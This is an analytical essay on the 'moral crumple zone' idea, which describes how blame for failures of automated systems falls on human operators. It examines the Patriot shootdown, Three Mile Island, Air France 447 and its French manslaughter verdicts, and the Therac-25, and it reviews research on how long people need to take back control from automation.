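# Moral Crumple Zones: Who Is Blamed When Automation Hands Control Back Too Late

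## What is a moral crumple zone?

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. A US Army officer came close to being one in 2003, during the invasion of Iraq. Radar interference caused the Patriot air defence system, which can track and fire on incoming missiles largely by itself, to show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer ordered the launchers to ready status, apparently not knowing or not remembering that the subordinate units were in automatic mode and would now fire without a further order. One fired an interceptor, which destroyed a US Navy F-18. The Patriot crew could have called it off only during its brief flight. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer for not terminating the engagement.

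John Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, thought the reprimand was unwarranted. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. He called the board's reasoning an obvious example of hindsight bias, the habit of judging a past decision by what became clear only afterward. He wrote that the crew did what the Army had trained them to do.

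### Elish's definition

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for cases where people may have "misattributed" responsibility to someone with only limited control over what an automated system did. The term applies only when the person had limited control and receives more blame than that control justifies. An operator who clearly saw the error, had the time and authority to stop it, and did nothing deserves the blame and is not a moral crumple zone. A powerless operator whom nobody blames is not one either.

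The word "misattributed" makes the term a judgment that blame was misplaced, so anyone who applies it to a real accident should give some account of how much control the person had and how much blame they got. Elish sets no threshold for "limited" control. Everyone who operates a complex machine has limited control over it in some sense, which makes the term easy to apply too broadly.

The metaphor comes from car design. A car's crumple zone folds up in a collision to absorb the force and protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology. The public still thinks the machine is sound, and pays less attention to designers, managers and others who may have had at least as much control as the operator.

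Unlike a car's crumple zone, which is always deliberate, a moral crumple zone can arise "accidentally or intentionally", according to Elish. Much of her argument concerns the accidental kind, in which the structure of a system and the news coverage after a crash push blame towards whoever sat nearest the controls. She therefore insists that the term means more than "scapegoat". Nobody has to pick the person who is blamed, because the risk of blame can come with the job before anything has gone wrong and before anyone knows who will be on shift.

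It also points to a different remedy, because clearing one person's name doesn't protect the next person in the same job. In MIT Technology Review's account of the article, Elish wants regulators to ask whether a system sets its operators up for failure. For self-driving cars, that means asking whether the safety driver, who sits in a test car ready to take over, has been given a reasonable role.

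An operator's control can be limited in several ways. Too little time is the obvious one for weapons, and Elish also describes operators who had limited knowledge or capacity, or who lacked the information or authority to put things right. Her two main cases are a reactor accident that lasted hours and an airliner crash that unfolded over minutes, and by her account the airline pilots should have had enough time to recover. So a person can be a moral crumple zone even with plenty of time, if the displays mislead them or nobody has given them the practice or the power to act. The Patriot officer lacked both time and information, since the console showed a missile that did not exist.

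### In the loop, on the loop and out of it

How much control a person has depends first on how designers divide the work between person and machine. Elish treats automation as a matter of degree and borrows a ten-level scale from the researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, and at the highest it makes every decision without human input. People who write about weapons usually distinguish only three arrangements. With a human "in the loop", the machine may find and track a target, but it does not fire until a person approves. With a human "on the loop", which engineers call supervisory control, the machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and may intervene. Under full autonomy, the machine acts and nobody can intervene.

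The Patriot system can operate under either of the two supervised arrangements with the same radar, missiles and crew. As Hawley describes it, the system in semi-automatic mode fires only if the operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it. If the crew hesitates, the system therefore holds fire in semi-automatic mode but launches the missile in automatic mode.

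This is why the time budget matters so much under supervisory control. The time budget is the period between the moment an operator could first know of a problem and the last moment when acting would help. If it runs out when the operator is in the loop and must approve each shot, the weapon doesn't fire, but if the operator is on the loop and can only intervene, the machine's error goes uncorrected. Not firing is also dangerous if the incoming missile is real. Hawley accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too fast for a person to approve each step, which was the reason for using automatic mode against them.

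These labels describe a system's design, but the system can operate very differently in practice. Hawley's lesson from Patriot is that a poorly trained crew makes a supervised system fully automated in effect. Air defence systems have had to operate under "positive human control" for about 20 years, but he says nobody ever clearly defined the phrase, and in his experience little more than "a warm body" at the console could satisfy it. A human in the loop can also have little real control. Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes*, from the summer of 2015, pointed out that a design can keep a human in the loop by asking them only to click "OK".

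The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes "operator-supervised" weapons that a person can override, so a Patriot in automatic mode appears to count as autonomous even with a full crew watching it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the US categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less on the technology's sophistication. It adds that international forums have no agreed definition.

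American policy does not require a human in the loop either, though many people assume it does. The Washington think tank CSIS noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase had never appeared in the Defense Department's policy. CSIS wrote this before the current text of January 2023. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

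### Announced handovers and silent failures

In a handover, automation passes control, or a decision, to a person. The system signals that it is giving up control in an announced handover. The other kind is a silent failure, where the system errs without any signal and the person has to notice the error and intervene.

Elish gave an example of each in the Slate essay *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016). When ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner in 2009, the autopilot disengaged amid lights and alarms. The pilots knew at once that they had to fly the aircraft, even if they understood little else. When a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a stopped van in 2016, the driver did nothing. The only sign of trouble was that the car, as the driver said afterwards, "did not brake as it normally does".

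Most military cases are silent failures, and the Patriot shot is typical. A system that mistakes interference for a missile reports no fault, because its software has registered what looks like a valid track. This is harder for the crew than taking over from a machine that has stopped working. They have to doubt a system that seems to be working normally while the console shows an incoming missile.

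That difference affects what a handback requirement can achieve. Such a rule makes a system return control to a human, or ask for human input, under stated conditions. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The rule therefore requires either an announced handover or a safe default, which is ending the engagement. But if the system's own data show a proper target inside the proper limits, as with a convincing false track, nothing triggers the rule and the operator gets no request.

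Silent failures also make the time budget hard to measure. When an alarm sounds, everyone can agree that the operator's time starts then. Without one, investigators have to decide afterwards when the operator could first have known, and by then they know the outcome. The Patriot board found that there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley accused the board of hindsight bias, in effect arguing that it had set the operator's starting point too early.

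Under 2011 guidance from US aviation regulators, an autopilot's design must leave the pilot three seconds to correct a malfunction in climb, cruise or descent, and one second while manoeuvring or on approach. The guidance describes these as delays "following pilot recognition" of the fault, whether from a warning or from the plane's odd movement. Read literally, that excludes the time it takes to notice the fault, which may be most of the problem when there is no warning. Elish and Hwang, who examine the guidance in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), knew of no studies that supported either figure.

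### Three meanings of "responsible"

Arguments about blame easily go wrong because "responsible" can mean at least three things, and one doesn't imply another. It can mean that a person helped cause the harm, deserves blame for it, or is legally liable for it.

The Patriot officer was part of the cause, because the system was in a mode where the order to ready the launchers amounted to an order to fire. Hawley and the board disagreed about whether the officer deserved blame. Whether the officer was legally answerable is a separate question, since a reprimand is an administrative sanction and falls well short of a conviction.

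Elish writes that the operators' actions "without a doubt" led to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and made it worse. Someone who is a moral crumple zone may therefore have done something wrong, but Elish objects that they are blamed out of proportion to their control. Her definition has the operator bearing "moral and legal responsibilities", yet she later says that the article concerns cultural perceptions of blame, mainly American ones, and not legal liability. She connects the two by suggesting that public perceptions influence formal judgments through press coverage and official accident reports. She adds that people who believe they were at fault may never use their legal rights.

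The law can also assign responsibility before anything happens. US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the autopilot does. One argument for this rule is that it tells everyone in advance whose job it is to pay attention. But people can mistake this legal assignment for a finding of moral fault. Directive 3000.09 can cause the same confusion, because it requires personnel to use proper judgment and care with AI and holds them "responsible" for how they develop, deploy and use it, but doesn't specify which kind of responsibility it means.

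Some writers fear that autonomous machines will create responsibility gaps, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm because a machine made the decision. Elish expects that the operator will often be held responsible anyway.

### From liability sponge to crumple zone

The idea grew out of a 2015 study by Elish and Tim Hwang, then working at the Data & Society research institute in New York, of how American courts and regulators had dealt with automation in the cockpit. From the 1950s onwards, courts fitted autopilots into existing law, and liability mostly stayed with airlines and especially pilots as machines took over more of the flying. Elish and Hwang had expected it to shift towards the people who designed autopilots. Manufacturers did lose when a plaintiff could prove a defect, but a crash tends to destroy the evidence. Elish and Hwang called the operator a "liability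 sponge" because the operator absorbs liability for actions spread across a whole system.

The term "moral crumple zone" does not appear in that study, but it was in print in Quartz by the summer of 2015, alongside "liability sponges". Unlike a sponge, a crumple zone absorbs in order to protect something else. The early wording was also more accusing. In Quartz, the human is a component that "is intended to bear the brunt" of the penalties, and the article warns that designers have an incentive to give drivers just enough control for courts to rule against the drivers every time. The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, which announced her talk at the We Robot conference in April 2016, has nearly the same sentence. By that June, in Slate, the human simply "bears the brunt", and the 2019 article keeps this milder version.

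The conference paper took its historical examples from aviation, nuclear energy and automated warfare. The published article kept the airliner and reactor cases and added self-driving cars, but it has no military case.

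## How does Elish's argument run, and do her cases support it?

Elish's argument starts with how automation divides control. Designers decide what a machine will do and what its operator will see. Managers decide how much training the operator gets and which repairs can wait. The machine does most of the minute-to-minute work, and the operator has whatever control is left. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot has to work with choices that other people made years earlier.

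Responsibility has not spread out in the same way. The US rule that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft has stayed the same for decades, and courts have consistently upheld it. Everyday language also puts responsibility on the operator. Elish points out that people who say "human error" usually mean the operator's error, although designers are human too. In 1974 Jerome Lederer, a leading air accident investigator, argued that "pilot error" did not explain why an accident happened. He wanted narrower categories, such as errors that the aircraft's design had induced.

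Journalists have to report on an accident long before investigators finish. Elish draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger space shuttle disaster and argued that media accounts strongly affect how people understand an accident. If early coverage concentrates on the person at the controls, that version can persist even after expert reports complicate it.

Meanwhile, the technology keeps its good reputation. A 1986 newspaper article said that the computers of the new Airbus A320 would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Elish sees a contradiction in this attitude, because people regard automation as safer than humans until something goes wrong, and then expect the human to step in and fix the problem. She says that automation has made flying significantly safer overall, and she doesn't oppose it.

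Hardly anyone would dispute that control over a complex system is distributed. Elish's claims about news coverage and reputations are empirical and could be false, and she relies mainly on two accidents to support them.

### Three Mile Island

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had been in commercial operation for only three months when it partly melted down on 28 March 1979. At about 4 am, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's own cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and a backup water supply started within seconds, but the water couldn't get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier and nobody had noticed. A relief valve that had opened to release pressure also jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it.

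The operators faced many alarms and error messages, but no instrument directly showed how much cooling water was left. They had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that the system had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that the automation had started. The reactor lacked adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its core melted.

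The operators made the accident worse. A journalist in a 1999 television documentary said that the plant "would have saved itself" if they had left the pumps alone. Elish replies that they made wrong decisions because they had wrong information. She also points out that the pipe had been giving trouble for weeks and that the managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to take shortcuts when testing the valves, to save time and money.

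This supports her claim that the operators had limited control, though they were limited by poor information far more than by time. Extra minutes would not have helped much while the tank still appeared full. The case also counts against the view that human intervention always adds safety, because the automation had started the right pumps and the operators turned them off.

The evidence about blame is more mixed. Elish cites a front-page Los Angeles Times headline, two weeks after the accident, that attributed it mainly to human error. An Associated Press story led with the operators' confusion and mentioned only at the end that control rooms are often poorly designed. Time's *Human error is to blame*, about an investigation by Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, fits the same pattern. But the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, was showing visitors a film that blamed "equipment failures,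 ambiguous instruments and operator failures". Time remarked that the film might now need editing. The company was publicly spreading the blame more widely than the magazine did, which is not quite what we would expect if blame flows away from companies.

Elish's use of the presidential inquiry, the Kemeny Commission (1979), is the weakest part of the case. She quotes its statement that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident, and she takes this as a contrast between faulty people and working technology. But just before that sentence, the commission explained that by "people-related" problems it meant not only the shortcomings of individuals but also problems with the whole "system" that manufactures, operates and regulates nuclear plants. Elish does mention that the commission found systemic problems, but the line she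 quotes is much less of an accusation against the operators than it looks on its own.

The *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* divides the causes in a similar way. Equipment failures started the accident and helped prevent the operators from recognising the plant's real condition. The operators' training was deficient, and they took some improper actions that turned a minor incident into a serious one. Physics Today reported that the commission did not think the operators were entirely to blame, but a magazine for physicists is weak evidence of what the public thought.

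Officials also criticised the organisations above the operators. According to Time's *Energy*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to fine Metropolitan Edison $155,000, the legal maximum. The Kemeny inquiry criticised the commission itself, calling its training standards "shallow". Elish does not name any operator who was fined, dismissed or prosecuted. For Three Mile Island, she documents blame in headlines and popular memory, which may be all her argument needs but is not evidence about punishment.

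### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 was carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its Pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. The autopilot could not work without consistent speed readings, so it disconnected. The flight computers also switched modes, from Normal Law to Alternate Law.

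The switch to Alternate Law removed the computers' protection against stalls. In Normal Law, they override any control movement that would cause one. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up, and the remedy is to push the nose down. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up.

France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders. These times run from the moment the autopilot disconnected.

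| Minutes and seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The copilot in the right-hand seat takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 0:11 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 0:31 | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts, and then sounds continuously for 54 seconds |
| 1:32 | The other copilot takes over the controls, and the first takes them back almost at once without saying so |
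| 1:37 | The captain returns, and within seconds the stall warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled |
| 4:23 | The recordings end |

Elish places the loss of coordination slightly earlier, 1 minute 17 seconds after the change of mode, and the impact about 4 minutes 20 seconds after the probes froze. In her account, one pilot was pushing forward while the other pulled back, and neither knew what the other was doing. An Airbus sidestick doesn't let one pilot feel the other's movements.

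The stall warning added to the confusion. When the measured speed falls below 60 knots, the system treats its readings of the wing's angle as invalid, and the warning stops. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but it made the readings valid again and set off the warning. A crew that did not understand the situation could easily think it had done the wrong thing.

Even so, Elish writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to fix what she calls a relatively simple problem. The evidence on time supports her. Experts in the later French criminal case thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, and according to the BEA it was at about that height when the captain came back. That suggests the pilots had at least a minute and a half, far more than the crew of a Patriot battery has once a missile is in flight. They made matters worse in the first part of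 that time. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, their inputs had taken the aircraft outside its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely.

The case shows a crew with limited capacity to respond, but it doesn't prove that people can't take over within seconds. The copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable speed readings there. The cockpit displayed no clear message that the readings disagreed. The BEA thought the crew probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed information.

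Elish adds that pilots lose skills when automation does the flying, and that the two copilots had far less varied experience than the captain. The captain had the most flying hours overall, but only 1,747 of them were on this type of aircraft, against 4,479 for the copilot in the left-hand seat. If Elish is right about lost skills, though, that copilot would have spent many of his hours watching the autopilot fly, which would have prepared him badly to take over when it stopped.

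Elish says that American outlets concentrated on the pilots, but her evidence is thin. She quotes one CNN report as typical. It described how the crew lost "cognitive control" and mentioned only later that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had started to replace the probes. The first Air France aircraft to get new probes received them on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. The BEA put the pilots' actions at the centre of its account, but it also listed poor training, missing cockpit information and failures to learn from earlier incidents.

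### The pilot as the only part that can fail

Elish argues that some of the pressure to blame pilots comes from how regulators certify autopilots. Under the certification guidance she cites, an autopilot is working correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified time to take control when something goes wrong, which is three seconds for some phases of flight. If the pilot gets that time and the aircraft still crashes, the autopilot has met its standard.

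The regulator certifies the autopilot as a piece of software, but in flight it works only in combination with a pilot and an aircraft, and no certificate covers how well they work together. If an accident results from how the pilot and the automation interacted, the paperwork has no category for that cause, and the pilot is the only part left that can be found to have malfunctioned.

The argument is good, but its application to the Airbus A330 is flawed. The guidance Elish cites is for "Part 23" aircraft, the American category for small planes, and the A330 falls under different rules. It is also an exaggeration to say the pilot's failure was the only one left to record, since the BEA recorded several others.

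The industry's rating for the loss of airspeed readings is a better-documented example of the same problem. The failure was classed as "major", one step below "hazardous", on the assumption that the crew would keep the aircraft under control, quickly recognise the problem and find the right procedure. The BEA concluded that the accident did not bear out these assumptions. It also found that earlier crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for lost airspeed, and that no reporting system had detected this.

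The failure therefore seemed tolerable because pilots were expected to handle it, but there was already evidence that they often didn't follow the procedure. The crew of Flight 447 made the same omission, which was their error but a predictable one. This is better evidence than any of the headlines for Elish's claim that the risk of blame can come with the job.

### What the French courts decided

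No court had yet ruled on whether Airbus and Air France were guilty when Elish published her article in 2019, and the outcome was uncertain. According to the chronology given by the Paris court of appeal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), investigating judges dismissed the case in August 2019. Appeal judges overruled them in May 2021 and sent both companies to trial, where a lower court acquitted them in April 2023. Prosecutors appealed, and on 21 May 2026, almost seventeen years after the crash, the appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and gave each the maximum fine of €225,000.

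According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the lower court accepted that the companies had been imprudent in some respects, but acquitted them because it found "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident. Companies make decisions about training or warning messages years before a crash, and many other people act in between. The pilot acts last, so the link between the pilot's actions and the crash is much easier to prove. Courts therefore have a reason to blame the nearest operator that doesn't depend on press coverage.

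The appeal judges thought that each of the faults listed in the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) had contributed to the deaths in an "indirect, but certain" way. Airbus had not provided a message that would explain the failure to the crew in its first seconds, had not introduced a suitable stall recovery procedure before the accident, and had been slow to tell airlines what it knew about the probes. Air France had trained its crews inadequately and had not made proper use of reports from pilots who met the same icing problem in 2008 and 2009.

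The court also faulted Airbus for the "major" rating. In its view, a rating of "hazardous" would have allowed the authorities to ground the aircraft, and the lower rating left the European regulator unable to order corrective action. But the BEA found that the regulator had itself reviewed the icing incidents, agreed with Airbus about how severe the failure was, and decided not to make new probes compulsory.

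The companies' lawyers had argued that only the pilots' faults caused the crash. The judges rejected this and held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", as quoted in Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). If "responsible" means having caused the crash, the ruling is hard to reconcile with the flight recorder data, which show that the pilots' inputs put the aircraft into the stall. It makes more sense as a judgment about who deserved the blame.

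The president of the victims' association said the verdict had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots. The French pilots' union SNPL (2026), which had joined the case as a civil party and had an interest in the result, said the crash could no longer be reduced to an isolated human error.

The convictions may be overturned. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and complained that the verdict contradicted both the earlier acquittal and the prosecutors' position at the first trial. Air France said it would appeal too. According to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), a lawyer for the families told Reuters that another full retrial was possible.

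As things stand, both companies have been convicted, but the pilots, who died in the crash, carried much of the public blame for years before that. The fines amount to a few minutes of either company's revenue, and no individual engineer or manager appears in the court's list of sentences. Analysts consulted by Reuters doubted that the ruling would change how regulators view the crash, which had not led to major technical changes. So the belief that the aircraft was basically sound seems to have persisted despite its manufacturer's conviction.

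In September 2026 a Paris court also convicted the airline Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter over a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people, and fined it €225,000, as France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reported. Given such convictions, Elish's cases can't show that companies generally avoid liability when automation fails. This doesn't refute her argument, which was about American public opinion rather than liability.

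### The radiation machine that got the blame

Elish does not think every automated system produces a moral crumple zone, and she offers the Therac-25 as a counterexample. This computerised radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. When a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine released radiation but displayed an error suggesting it had not. The technician would then repeat the dose. Investigators traced the fault to the software, patients and families sued the manufacturer, and the New York Times put "Computer Mistake" in a headline.

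Elish draws several conditions from the comparison. A moral crumple zone is most likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident, before anyone knows the cause. The Therac-25 overdoses became public almost two years after they began, by which time investigators had assigned the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way of knowing that anything was wrong unless patients complained of pain, whereas the Three Mile Island operators at least knew they had a malfunction and the Air France pilots had enough information to react. The Therac-25 also did not do what its designers intended. Elish says the other two systems did, even though their designs contributed to the accidents.

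The delay that may have protected the technicians was bad for patients. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of lessons from past disasters, attributes the delay partly to overconfidence in the machine's design, which led people to systematically ignore or discount the incidents. The technology therefore kept its reputation for a while without anyone needing to blame an operator.

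It's hard to tell which of these conditions matters, because the Therac-25 differs from the other two cases in publicity, in what the operator could know and in the kind of fault. If the operator's ignorance is what matters, operators should usually escape blame for silent failures. The Patriot shootdown casts doubt on this, because the Army board recommended a reprimand after a failure that the console did not reveal.

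A more serious problem is that Elish chose Three Mile Island and Flight 447 because they illustrate her idea, which she calls a "provocation" to rethink how people assign responsibility. Her other main example, the fatal Uber test-car crash of 2018, was still unresolved when she wrote. Two accidents chosen this way and a handful of headlines can show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is. A fair test would need a sample of accidents picked without knowing who had taken the blame.

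A sample like that would probably include the Boeing 737 MAX. Kroll and colleagues write that commercial pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem, and that pilots did not learn about important differences in how it worked. Fatal accidents followed. The whole fleet was grounded for well over a year, even though the enormous publicity and the pilots' lack of information seem to make this a good setting for a moral crumple zone. Elish could answer that she allows an exception for "egregious product defects". That answer works only if an egregious defect can be identified before it has been blamed for the accident. Otherwise almost any accident in which the manufacturer took the blame could count as an exception.

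## Can a person take back control in the seconds available?

Elish's argument depends on how little control a person has when automation fails. Psychologists have measured one part of this, the time people need to take over, mostly in driving simulators. Their results are an imperfect guide to what a weapons crew could do, but they show which parts of a takeover are quick and which are slow.

### From noticing to taking effect

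A takeover has five stages. The person has to notice that something is wrong, understand the situation, decide what to do and act, and then the action has to take effect. The stages can overlap, since a driver may reach for the wheel before working out why the car is beeping, but all five still have to fit in the time available.

Most driving studies measure only until the driver first moves the wheel or brake, so they leave out what happens afterward. Wang and Zhou (2026) examined that stage in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, using recordings from real roads of cars with partial automation, which controls steering and speed while the driver watches the road. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. Wang and Zhou tracked the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would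 take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these takeovers, it fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before.

When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the automation disengaged. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had started to act while the automation was still on. Time to collision can keep falling even when a driver brakes promptly, because the car needs time to slow down and the one in front may be slowing too.

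### How quickly drivers take over

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. They measured take-over time from when the warning was given or the hazard appeared until the driver first intervened. The mean was 2.72 seconds, but averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

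Some of this spread comes from how much time drivers had. They took 2.25 seconds on average in very urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where drivers had little reason to hurry. Takeover times therefore reflect both how fast drivers can respond and how fast they choose to.

Average takeover times are also a poor guide to what is safe, because crashes tend to involve the slowest drivers, and the averages leave out people who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't show how large a time budget would be safe.

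When drivers set their own pace, the time they take to regain control varies widely. According to Wang and Zhou, drivers in an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, which involved no emergency, took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes a similar study of 97 people in two simulators. Each did eight motorway drives, and during most of them had another activity, such as watching a film, playing Tetris, reading a magazine or pretending to eat popcorn. They had 30 seconds to take over after the car's signal, and the researchers told them to do so as soon as they felt ready and safe.

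Some people took more than ten seconds to take back control, the limit allowed by the rules for one type of self-driving car. Even putting the lid back on a pen could delay them. People using phones tended to take over faster, but often because they kept using the phone as they started to drive. Those takeovers would count as good if judged only by speed.

### Hands on the wheel come first

Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed each step of taking back control. They tested 60 drivers aged 20 to 76 in a simulated car travelling at 120 km/h. Some drove manually, some watched the automation, and others read or played Tetris on a tablet until the car signalled them to take over. These are the times by which 90% of the highly distracted drivers had taken each step.

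| Step after the request | Seconds |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 |
| First looks at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 |

Some of these drivers were therefore in control of the car for several seconds before they had checked their speed or what was behind them. A glance is only a rough sign of understanding, since people can look in a mirror and take nothing in. Lu, Happee and de Winter cite research finding that a visually distracted driver needs about seven seconds to regain awareness, so the figure depends on what researchers count as awareness. In the Department for Transport study, people rarely checked their mirrors after the request.

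*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to harsher acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Emergencies make people react quickly and also make crashes more likely, so this doesn't mean slower reactions are safer. The review also associates urgent requests with takeover times about 37% longer, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that urgency made people faster. Because the findings conflict on such a basic point, I would not rely much on any single number from this literature.

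*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies that could be compared, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended budget left another 6 seconds. Most of the recommended time is therefore for what happens after the driver has taken control.

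The same researchers tested 57 drivers in a simulator for *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025). The car was travelling at 100 km/h and was seven seconds from a collision scene when it signalled the driver to take over. Takeovers went best when the driver still had five or six seconds left after taking control. Since everyone started with seven seconds, those drivers must have taken control within one or two, so the result may partly reflect that people who react quickly also drive better.

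In denser traffic, drivers braked harder and came closer to a collision. A harder memory task before the takeover also brought them closer to a collision, and they felt more at risk, but they didn't ask for significantly more time. People may misjudge how much time they need.

### Bainbridge's irony

Drivers drive most days, but the operator of a highly automated system may hardly ever do the job by hand. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote mainly about industrial plants, pointed out that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, including the abnormal situations that nobody worked out how to automate. The operator therefore gets the hardest cases without the routine work that would have been practice for them.

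Physical skills fade without use. An expert operator who has spent months watching a machine may handle it like a beginner, overcorrecting and then having to correct again. Yet when a person needs to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than normal.

The operator also lacks a feel for the current situation. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this and can act only on minimal information.

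She also objected to the idea of having a person supervise a computer. If the computer decides faster than a person can and uses more information, the person can't check its reasoning as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Long watches make this worse, because even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

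Bainbridge was making an argument, not reporting an experiment of her own. The copilots' lack of practice on Flight 447 fits it well.

### What is known about air-defence crews

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco applied similar ideas to air defence in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005). They wrote that operators had gone from controlling engagements to supervising them, and that this tends to cause people to lose track of the situation and their skills to decay. They admitted that the supervisor's job in air defence was still poorly understood, including how to train anyone for it.

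*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a presentation for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives rough times for the steps before a Patriot launch. Detecting an enemy launch takes about 20 seconds. The crew then needs 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify the target, and another 20 to choose a launcher and load data into the missile. In total, it takes 50 to 100 seconds before a Patriot missile leaves the launcher. By Bertuccelli's figures, an Iraqi Al Samoud missile was in the air for only three or four minutes.

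This evidence is thin. Bertuccelli gives no sample or method for the step times, and suggests that researchers had hardly studied Patriot from the operator's perspective. Both works are more than twenty years old, and neither is about drone operators. Armed forces may well have better figures that they don't publish.

Anyone estimating how quickly a weapons crew can take back control therefore has to rely, cautiously, on data from driving. A trained operator at a console should notice a request to take over sooner than a driver playing Tetris. But identifying an unknown aircraft on a radar screen is probably harder than seeing that a lane is blocked.

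### A worked time budget

In a hypothetical engagement, a missile approaches at 300 metres per second. The radar first detects it 25 km away, and the defenders must hit it by the time it is 8 km away. The missile covers the 17 km between those points in about 57 seconds.

The crew doesn't get all of that time, because the machine needs 10 seconds to classify the track and the interceptor needs 9 seconds to reach the missile. That leaves about 38 seconds for a person to understand the situation and decide. If the machine spends an extra 30 seconds trying to resolve an unclear track before it hands the decision over, the person has about 8 seconds.

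| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 600 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 25 km to 8 km | 57 s | 28 s |
| Machine classifies the track | 10 s | 10 s |
| Interceptor flies | 9 s | 9 s |
| Left for the human | 38 s | 9 s |
| Left if the machine asks 30 s late | 8 s | None |

Bertuccelli estimated that verifying and identifying a target takes 10 to 60 seconds. Thirty-eight seconds would be enough for the easier cases, but 8 seconds would not be enough for any of them. After about 8 seconds, the distracted drivers had switched off the automation, but many had not yet looked in the mirror. An operator could press a button in that time but would have little basis for choosing which one.

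The operator has no say over the 30-second delay. It depends on how long the designers let the machine keep trying before it asks.

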